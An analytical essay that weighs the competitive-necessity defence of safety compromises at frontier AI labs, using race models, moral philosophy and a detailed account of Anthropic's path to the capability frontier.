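# Compromises justified by competitive necessity at safety-focused AI labs

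## The argument from competition and two ways of reading it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, meaning they are among the few companies able to build the most capable AI models of their time. For most of their history, all three have said they would build AI more carefully than others. Each has also made decisions about its pace, funding, testing times or military work that are hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. Each has defended some of these decisions by arguing that its rivals were going to do the same thing anyway and that a lab that refused would have fallen behind.

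That defence can be sound. It can also excuse almost anything, because a frontier lab always has rivals.

### Labs that promised to take care

A safety-focused lab is a frontier lab that gives reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason for its existence. OpenAI set out its reason in its 2018 Charter, which said it feared that the last stretch of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race that left no time for precautions. The company defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values and its concern for safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter also gives a reason to keep competing. OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities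 to have any effect on how AGI turned out, since advocacy alone would not be enough.

OpenAI's later strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, still listed the promise to step aside among the arrangements meant to guard against bad incentives, along with a cap on shareholders' earnings. OpenAI has since restructured into a for-profit business and, as Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, removed "safely" from its mission statement. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the company's April 2026 principles no longer mention stepping aside.

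A group of former OpenAI staff led by Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. It is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the founding idea as a middle way between not building AI, which would forgo its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. Anthropic would build carefully and still succeed commercially, which would make safety something AI companies compete on. The company calls this the race to the top.

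DeepMind fits the definition more loosely. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, and Legg in particular spoke early and publicly about the dangers. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders made an ethics board part of the deal. But DeepMind has belonged to a large advertising business ever since, and it never had a founding document as specific as OpenAI's Charter that outsiders could hold it to.

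Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are safety frameworks, published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Each lab names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests new models for signs of them. If the signs appear, the lab is supposed to have certain protections in place before it goes further. The labs write these policies themselves and can change them, so much of the dispute about compromise is over those changes.

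### The competitive-necessity defence

A concession is a decision that departs from a lab's earlier statement, commitment or declared principle. The competitive-necessity defence of a concession has five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whether or not this lab takes part.
2. How dangerous that AI turns out to be depends on who builds it and how.
3. This lab would build it more carefully than whoever took its place, or its presence makes the others more careful.
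4. Refusing the concession would cost the lab its place at the frontier, or make losing that place appreciably more likely.
5. Losing the place would do more harm than the concession does.

The first three premises are the same for every concession. They give a lab that believes them a reason to be at the frontier, but to justify accepting a particular investor or shortening a particular test, the lab also needs the last two. Those are claims about one decision at one time. Evidence can support or undermine them, and a lab can be wrong about them even if it is right about AI in general.

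The general part has serious defenders. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September 2026 that the United States cannot pause because China will not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei argues that safeguards, careful training, the ability to look inside a model and a developer's willingness to hold it back all change the odds, so when there are many developers, it matters a great deal how each of them works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the hopeful part of this view, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without arguing for it. The complaint has some force, because even the most careful conduct may well reduce the risk without making it small.

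In its strategy statement, OpenAI gave a reason for a careful lab to work at the frontier rather than a step behind, saying that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a catalogue of common objections to slowing down from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes a related argument. It holds that safety work may go best just before the dangerous system arrives, in which case a developer should get as close as possible, then stop and do the safety work. This argument does not justify a lab that gets close and does not stop.

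The other answer is the race to the top. If a careful company does well, customers, recruits and legislators start to expect the same practices from its rivals, which adopt them to keep up. A company far behind the leaders cannot exert this pressure. But the mechanism works only while the careful company remains visibly more careful than its rivals, and each concession reduces that difference.

### The racing charge and the constrained-actor account

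The racing charge is the view that a safety-focused lab behaves like any competitor and uses its mission to excuse doing so. A company that cared only about winning would train the largest models it could afford, raise money from anyone who would provide it, and cut back testing when a rival was about to launch. It would also talk a lot about safety, because customers and legislators like to hear it and many of the best researchers will not work at a lab that doesn't. A lab that compromises whenever it faces competitive pressure does the same things, which raises the question of whether its mission affects its conduct.

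Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown when his company, Anthropic, was ahead of its competitors. Anthropic was preparing to go public, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf argues that the development of any new technology tends to follow profit, and that only regulation changes this. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, is harsher and says that existential risk serves as marketing for Anthropic.

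Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios. In the same report, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

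There is also a structural point, and to my mind's-eye critic it would matter more than anyone's sincerity.

If every lab cites the others as its reason for hurrying, the labs themselves make up most of the competition that each describes as an outside force.

The constrained-actor account is the view that the lab would act more cautiously if its rivals did, and makes only the compromises that competition forces on it. Its defenders argue that one company controls little. If one lab stops, they say, its customers move to another within days and the frontier keeps advancing. The lab that stopped can no longer study the most capable models, set an example that others have to follow, or speak to governments as a developer of those models. The defenders therefore think that critics who accuse the lab of racing are wrong to infer that it shares its rivals' motives because it behaves as they do.

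Some of the evidence would be unlikely if the labs cared only about winning the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, saying that no lab could ease off alone under "intense competitive pressure". Many of them would presumably lose money in a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said in the same post that Anthropic was trying its best. Companies do not usually promote themselves with such warnings. Still, a lab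 with no wish to slow down would also want people to believe that nobody can slow down alone, so the petition is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests.

### Two labs and a payoff table

According to Trent, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed with Amodei's September essay. The usual explanation for why people who agree that they should all slow down would still need an essay about it is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. In a simple example, two labs can each hold back or race. The first number in each cell is what Lab A gets and the second is what Lab B gets. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

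| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So Lab A races in either case, Lab B reasons the same way, and they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the labs' position.

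Suppose instead that a lab gets 2 for racing while the other holds back, because it cares more about the added danger than about the lead, and that the other payoffs don't change. Racing is still the best reply to a lab that races, but holding back is now the best reply to a lab that holds back, so two labs that trust each other can both hold back and get 3 each. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

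The two readings of a safety-focused lab differ only in the lab's payoff from racing while its rival slows down, which is 4 on the racing charge and 2 on the constrained-actor account. Both kinds of lab race while rivals race, so an observer learns little about which kind a lab is by watching it concede under pressure. Support for a binding treaty doesn't cleanly separate them either, since a lab with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs also prefers mutual restraint (3) to mutual racing (1) and would sign. The two kinds behave differently when the rival slows down and nothing compels the lab to follow.

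How large the danger is can decide which game the labs are in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race in which a player either always develops safely or always unsafely, and unsafe development carries a chance *p* of a disaster that wipes out the player's winnings. These are the expected payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | Other player always safe | Other player always unsafe |
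|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

When *p* is below about 0.515, unsafe development pays whatever the other player does. Between 0.515 and about 0.921 the players are in an assurance game, where both-safe and both-unsafe are each stable. Above that, only safe development is stable. (At the very bottom, when *p* is under roughly 0.13, two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones and there is no dilemma at all.)

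In that game, a disaster ruins only the player who caused it. The disaster that worries the labs would strike everybody, which makes the problem worse. If a second racer adds nothing to the overall danger, the safe player's 5.4 shrinks by the same factor as the unsafe player's 68, and racing is the better response to a racer at every value of *p* short of certainty. The core of the labs' argument is that if others are going to endanger everyone anyway, one lab's restraint achieves nothing. But this depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. The danger that a model adds to what rivals' models already create is its marginal risk, and a lab that treats its own as zero has assumed most of its conclusion.

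### Does racing prove that there is a race?

The discussion so far has assumed that building AI first is a prize. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), an essay on the AI Impacts blog, disputes this. It argues that the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that doing so is in their interest. Grace imagines a room of chess champions playing hard in a tournament where all the prizes go to the winner at checkers. Their playing chess does not make it a chess tournament, and their strategy is a mistake. The image in the title makes the same point about AI. Several cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the contents first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so a city has no reason to haul harder just because its neighbours are hauling.

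In an earlier essay for Time, Grace argued that AI differs from a classic arms race, in which one side can at least get ahead and win. The winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case even an entirely selfish person would lose by rushing.

The objection matters because developers use the idea of a race to justify their decisions. Grace says they invoke it to justify moving fast even when this does great harm to other people, and to justify giving up on coordination because they presume the other players are immovably committed to winning. Both justifications depend on the incentives themselves being those of a race.

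A defender of the labs can answer that they really do compete for customers, staff and investors, and that a lab can lose this competition whatever superintelligence turns out to be like. That is true, and it shows that a lab can lose something by refusing a concession, but not that the loss is worth avoiding. If superintelligence turns out to be disastrous for whoever builds it, a lab that dropped out of the race is no worse off for having done so.

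Newer theory supports a position between Grace and the labs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed, while safety research slowly raises the level of capability that is safe. At intermediate levels of hazard, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the same two firms with the same incentives could settle into either. A higher hazard, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favour pacing. But the racing equilibrium persists even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities possibly can. Firms stuck in it need a way to slow down together, which one firm's extra spending on safety will not provide.

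*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the threshold at which racing becomes worthwhile into a part due to discounting (the firm cares less about later harm), a part due to the hazard externality (much of the harm would fall on others) and a part due to the contest. Only the last part comes from competition. A lab with no rivals could still go too fast because it was impatient or because others would bear the harm, and the competitive-necessity defence does not justify that.

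### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known formal model of the problem, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes a race among *n* teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

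In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all teams choose the same safety level and one considers lowering its level slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times *e*. But the team already had a 1-in-*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the reduction only raises its risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), so the teams settle there, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, they settle at complete safety.

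Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows its own capability and the case in which everyone knows everyone's. Setting *μ* = 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
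| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case. Adding teams increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high enough. Then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. Comparing the columns shows, surprisingly, that knowing other teams' capabilities raises the danger, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety that an uninformed team lacks.

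Applied to the labs' history, the model creates difficulties for both sides. No team in it wants a disaster, yet the teams take large risks, which is exactly the constrained actor's complaint. But founding another lab adds a team, and a lab that treats a rival's victory as a catastrophe raises *e*. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing and assist a rival would have lowered both the number of teams and *e*. The model leaves out what the race to the top depends on, because its teams all have the same priorities and none can make another more careful by example. It also has a single finish line, whereas real labs release one AI model after another and can change course in between.

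### When a concession pays

The defence can be put as a sum. Let *V* be the reduction in risk that the lab provides by staying at the frontier, and *q* the added chance of losing its place if it refuses the concession. Refusing then costs *qV* on average. Conceding has three costs of its own: *c*, the direct risk from the thing conceded; *s*, the risk from rivals copying it; and *d*, the loss of the lab's distinctiveness, meaning the part of *V* that disappears because the lab has become more like everyone else. Conceding pays only if

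*qV* > *c* + *s* + *d*.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the lab's presence at the frontier lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points (*V* = 2), refusing the concession adds a 10% chance of losing that place (*q* = 0.1), *c* is 0.05, and *s* is 0.10. If the concession does not affect the lab's character, *d* is 0 and the concession passes, because *qV* is 0.20 and *c* + *s* + *d* is only 0.15. If it changes the lab's character enough to lose 0.3 points of the lab's benefit, *d* is 0.3 and the concession fails, because the sum rises to 0.45.

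With these numbers, the answer reverses once *d* exceeds 0.05, a fortieth of *V*. The answer therefore depends on the term that is easiest to overlook and hardest to measure. The lab gets no direct record of the loss when its staff grow used to giving way or when legislators stop treating it as different from other labs.

Small concessions can also add up in a way that is easy to miss when a lab judges each one separately. Suppose that each concession reduces distinctiveness by 0.04 and the other figures stay the same. The first passes, 0.20 against 0.19, but it lowers *V* to 1.96. Two more lower *V* to 1.88, and a fourth identical concession then fails, 0.188 against 0.19. A lab that still uses the *V* it had at its founding will accept both the fourth and the fifth.

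Critics who accuse the lab of racing are in effect claiming that *V* is zero or negative, because the lab speeds up the race more than it makes the race safer. If they are right, no concession is ever justified. Defenders of the labs think *V* is high. Outsiders cannot observe *V* or *q* directly, and the people best placed to estimate them own shares in the company.

### "Everyone's doing it" and "someone else will"

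Philosophers were debating both excuses long before AI companies used them. The ethicist Ronald Green took up the first in *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (1991), with business managers in mind, and proposed five conditions under which other people's bad conduct can justify joining in. One condition concerns harm that refusing would unavoidably cause to oneself, and another concerns such harm to other people. Green uses "unavoidably" strictly. He requires an impartial weighing of the alternatives, and he counts economic hardship as unavoidable if every way of escaping it leads to something worse, such as going out of business. Two more conditions concern the rule that one's conduct would set if it were public, and whether that rule would encourage others to behave badly.

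Green had the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe in mind for the condition about harm to other people. Council members often argued that their cooperation prevented something worse. Green thought the moral logic of that argument was valid but the facts were usually, tragically, against it. The labs' situation is nothing like theirs, but "if we refuse, someone worse takes over" has the same form, and Green's verdict is a reason to spend most of one's effort checking the facts.

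Green also cites Thomas Hobbes, who held that a person need not obey the laws of nature when nobody else does and obedience "procures his own certain ruin". Hobbes added that this exemption ends once the person has enough security that others will keep the same laws.

Richard De George replied in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991) that "everybody's doing it" is not usually a moral justification. Children try it on their parents without success, and when Abraham asked God to spare Sodom for the sake of ten just men, he never suggested that anyone was just for doing what the rest did. De George's objection applies to the labs when a concession is wrong in itself. It is weaker when an act is objectionable only because of its effects, as is arguably true of most of the labs' concessions.

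The second excuse is that of a scientist who is offered work on chemical weapons and says, truthfully, that somebody else will take the job if the scientist declines. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, takes this excuse seriously. Glover judges acts by their consequences and so has to accept that an act is not wrong if it really makes no difference. But a hired killer or a torturer could use the same excuse, since they would be replaced too, and Glover responds by looking harder for differences that such acts do make.

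Even if someone else would take a job that a scientist disapproves of, the scientist's choice usually has several side effects. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, which the next applicant might not do. Refusing on principle has some effect on colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Years of doing work one disapproves of, for subtle reasons, can also corrupt a person. Some effects feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it, and Glover calls these spirals. He concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still be right to take the job, but someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would be in a different position. A frontier lab is much closer to Russell's position, because its rivals quickly read every policy change it makes.

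Glover also has an argument about small contributions. In his example, a hundred villagers each have a plate of a hundred beans for lunch, and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every plate. The villagers lose their whole lunch, though no single bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Labs that each defend a weaker safeguard by pointing to its small marginal risk are in a similar position.

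Still, Glover is wary of putting one's own moral purity first. Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me". Glover thinks that somebody who lives by that principle may be keeping their own record spotless while other people suffer for it. A safety-focused lab would be open to the same criticism if it gave up frontier development for the sake of its conscience and left things worse.

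### Five tests

The sum and the ethics together yield five questions to put to any concession.

Necessity depends on what the lab would have lost by refusing. It corresponds to *q* and to Green's requirement that the harm be unavoidable. The defence holds only if refusing would have threatened the lab's place at the frontier; losing some revenue or a few months is not enough. The best evidence is whether a rival that refused the same thing survived.

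Another question is whether a smaller concession would have been enough. A lab may need more capital without needing it from a particular government. Labs can often show quite easily that they had to do something, and can then conclude without further argument that they had to do what they did.

Candour is whether the lab said openly what it gave up and why. Green's concern with public rules supports candour, because a lab that hides a concession is relying on a rule it would not want others to adopt. Glover would allow a few exceptions, since he accepts that an act can occasionally be right only if it stays secret, but he adds that the harms of deceit grow once such cases become common. Openness can also do harm, because a lab that announces a lower standard makes it easier for rivals to copy, which raises *s*. But quiet retreats do more damage to a company whose claim to its position rests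 on trust.

Reversibility is whether the concession ends when the pressure eases. It is the second half of Hobbes's rule and, of the five questions, the one most directly relevant to the disputed cell of the payoff table. A constrained actor returns to its old standard once rivals adopt it, or at least writes down the conditions under which it would, while a racer keeps what it has gained. But pressure at the frontier has seldom eased for long, so there is little evidence, and some concessions, such as selling part of the company, cannot be undone.

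The remedy criterion is whether the lab sought rules binding everyone. A company that says competition forces it to compromise ought to want that competition regulated, and Grace's second complaint was that talk of a race becomes a reason for not trying. Support for rules in general proves little, since a racer in a prisoner's dilemma would also sign a treaty, and a leader may welcome a slowdown that preserves its lead. Support counts for more when the lab would lose something under the rule that its rivals would not, and when its lobbyists ask for the same thing as its chief executive.

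## Anthropic's move to the capability frontier

In its early years, Anthropic led several people to believe that it would build AI models close to the best in the world but let others release the best ones first. By 2026 it was ahead of its competitors. The company justifies this by arguing that a careful developer has more influence on its rivals when it leads them. Whether it broke a promise depends on what it had said, and the strongest versions of the promise come from people's memories of what Anthropic told them.

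### What Anthropic wrote and what investors heard

Anthropic's fullest early statement is *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023. It does not commit the company to staying behind any other developer. Anthropic wrote that it must "make every effort" to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies, but also that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier".

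Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, that the company should not be "racing ahead", building far bigger models than other organisations or stirring up hype about the latest advances, but that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter, but that once it had happened, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier".

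Some people remember a firmer commitment. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen recalled a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 in which the plan was for Anthropic to invest heavily in scale and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but to give the public only second-best models and wait for somebody else to raise the standard. According to a second-hand account from a critic of the company, Nishad Singh, a former executive of the crypto exchange FTX and another early investor, formed the same impression as Moskovitz.

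Employees deny that there was a promise. Evan Hubinger wrote in March 2024 that, before joining, he never got the impression that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art. He described the strategy at that time as an "amorphous" one of thinking carefully about when to release and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. Other employees reportedly said at a social gathering that Anthropic had never explicitly committed to holding back, though it might have been trying to do so a couple of years earlier.

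These accounts are easier to reconcile than either side tends to admit. Moskovitz and Gwern recalled much the same policy, so Amodei probably did describe something like it. But a chief executive can describe the current strategy to an investor without promising to keep it. Anthropic can still be faulted for doing little to correct the impression that it had made such a promise. It benefited from that impression, since people worried about AI are more willing to fund or join a lab that they think is not racing.

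### Holding Claude back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and explained in *Core Views* that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Even then, some people in the AI safety community asked Anthropic not to deploy Claude because they feared that another chatbot would accelerate a race between Google and Microsoft.

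This decision is good evidence for the constrained-actor account, because a company that cared only about winning would hardly have held back a working chatbot while nobody else had a popular one. It also matches the rule Gwern reported, which was to let another company go first and then catch up.

The journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI gives some indication of how much Anthropic achieved by withholding its product in 2022. According to Hao, Amodei had argued at OpenAI, after the language model GPT-2, that the company should scale up as fast as possible but not immediately release the result. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, researchers at Google and Meta pressed for more resources, but their leaders held back. DeepMind did put more into language models, but Google's executives changed their minds because of ChatGPT. If Hao is right, a popular product did much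 more to start the race than the model underneath it, so the product Anthropic withheld mattered more than the model.

OpenAI released its own product within months, so Anthropic's restraint can have delayed the race only briefly. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot but kept its place at the frontier.

### From the investor pitch to Claude 3

In a pitch deck that leaked in 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Critics took this as a plan to win a race. Gwern suggested a reading that leaves room for restraint, in which the best-funded labs might become a stable pair, like Intel and AMD in processors, with stronger models in reserve that would make a newcomer's challenge hopeless. Anthropic could then be the second of the pair and still be too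 far ahead for newcomers to catch.

That reading is coherent, but it requires investors to give billions to a company that never intends to sell the best product. Gwern answered this doubt by alluding to OpenAI, which had raised even more while telling investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The need for such sums was foreseeable. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the founders had seen models improve with scale when training one cost $1,000 or $10,000, and had forecast that the trend would continue up to models costing $10 billion. If that forecast was right, staying close to the frontier would require more money than philanthropy usually supplies. Some of the later pressure therefore followed from the original plan, which weakens any claim that competition took the company by surprise.

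In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set a different kind of limit. The understanding that Gwern and Moskovitz described concerned rank: Anthropic would not get ahead of its rivals. The policy concerned safeguards: Anthropic would not get ahead of its own protections. A lab can keep the second undertaking from first place. Hubinger summarised the new strategy as writing commitments that ensured Anthropic did not contribute to catastrophic risk, then scaling within them. Anthropic did not announce that one kind of restraint had replaced the other, and several people who followed the company closely read the policy without noticing. (In 2026 it dropped the policy's promise to pause, so the replacement lost much of its force too.)

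The release of Claude 3 in March 2024 made the dispute public. Anthropic presented the new models as better than their peers, said that model intelligence was nowhere near its limits and promised frequent updates. Critics replied that the company had either exaggerated or advanced the capability frontier after letting people think it would not. Defenders pointed out that Claude 3 was not much better than OpenAI's year-old GPT-4, except on a test of graduate-level science questions, and that it did worse than the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on some measures.

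The defenders have a point that a model roughly equal to a rival's year-old product does not advance the frontier. But the announcement was a fair example of stirring up the excitement that Amodei had said Anthropic should avoid. The defense based on scores also stopped applying soon afterwards, because later Claude models regularly advanced the frontier.

### The scale of competition in 2026

*Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's founding idea and finances, traces the company's fundraising from its first large round, $124 million in May 2021, to a $30 billion round in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion.

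*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin made about the company that autumn. The first four concern the scale of its competition: an in-house chip design team, $500 billion in deals for computing power, Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks, and massive internal use of computing power to accelerate AI research.

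The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* supports the figure for the deals, giving a slightly higher total. *Two Anthropics* had put the company's commitments through 2028 at roughly $78 billion, so most of the larger sum is presumably either newer or due later. The total is in tension with what Amodei told Fortune after OpenAI's deals had passed $1 trillion. He called such announcements "kind of frothy" and said businesses should be bringing in cash, "not setting cash on fire". In another interview, which The Decoder reported, he said that Anthropic was buying about as much compute as the biggest players, and that a company that bought for a boom in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the boom came a year late.

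Public evidence for the chip team is indirect. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* points to a chip made to Anthropic's requirements, though an outside partner could be doing much of the design.

Calvin's 26% figure comes from Anthropic. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported it on 17 September, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's share on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" roughly means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while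 people supervise. The share of work Claude led had been under 1% in February. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

A company's model is not an ideal source on its own importance, but other evidence points the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also examined internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

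The spending on accelerating research is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its computing power, which IT之家 reports was taken over one week in July. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, so the split is a poor guide to total effort. That is fair, but it also makes the measure a poor defence against Calvin's complaint, because Anthropic could assign many people to safety and still use most of its computing power to develop AI faster.

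According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied to Calvin that these four items were ordinary business and predated the September call to slow down. The reply addresses the complaint that Anthropic acted against that call, but treating competition at the frontier as ordinary business is itself a change from what investors heard in 2022.

The growing role of AI in research also undermines the old compromise of building strong models but not releasing them. In 2022, a lab that did this could reasonably hope that it was not speeding up the field much. But a model that leads a quarter of the work on its successor advances the lab's capabilities even if the lab never releases it.

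### "You can't do safety from second place"

Another of Calvin's complaints is that Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump published the accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026), and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes its standards as voluntary. Mowshowitz reproduced Calvin's list on 27 October, so the remark dates from the four weeks between the two dates. The list attributes it to Anthropic without naming a speaker, so there is no good evidence that Amodei said it himself. He did not disown the remark, and he conceded that the company could have handled it and two other items on the list better.

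Amodei's written position is milder. In the second pacing essay, Amodei says that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward "with more force". Amodei adds in a footnote that it still works from behind, but less powerfully. Amodei also admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and says that Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension, imperfectly and with many mistakes.

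If the footnote is right, the remark about second place is wrong. The footnote also means that Anthropic has to compare first place with a close second, since nobody is proposing that it choose between first place and irrelevance.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's influence lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points when it leads and by 1.6 points when it is a close second. The extra influence from leading then lowers the risk by 0.4 points. If leading also speeds up the field enough to add 0.5 points of risk, Anthropic does more good in second place, even though the race to the top works better when it leads. Amodei acknowledges both effects but doesn't estimate their size.

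A defender can argue that no lab can aim precisely for second place. Rivals' plans are secret, training takes months, and a company that eases off may end up fourth, with fewer customers and less money for the next model. This is a serious argument for trying to stay near the front, but a less convincing one for committing half a trillion dollars to computing power, which goes well beyond keeping a margin for error.

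### Whether rivals followed

Safety frameworks are the standard example of the race to the top. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and the three policies have a similar structure. *Two Anthropics* points out that similar regulatory pressure could have made the policies converge even without Anthropic's influence.

The timing gives some support to the explanation that government pressure led labs to publish safety policies. The British government was asking leading labs for written policies in the autumn of 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework days before a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such documents. But laws that require large developers to publish frameworks, such as California's SB 53, came after the labs had written theirs and cannot have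 caused them. Anthropic may also have influenced its rivals through regulation, since a lab that writes a policy and then helps turn the idea into law is partly responsible for its rivals' compliance. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

The frameworks are moderate evidence that Anthropic led rivals to raise their standards, but poor evidence that it needed the leading model to do so. When Anthropic had this success, its most famous in setting an example, in September 2023, its best public model, Claude 2, was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

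Amodei's other evidence concerns recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Amodei says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, and it would work for any lab that excellent researchers want to join, including one in second place. Amodei does not name a practice that spread this way, so outsiders have no example to check.

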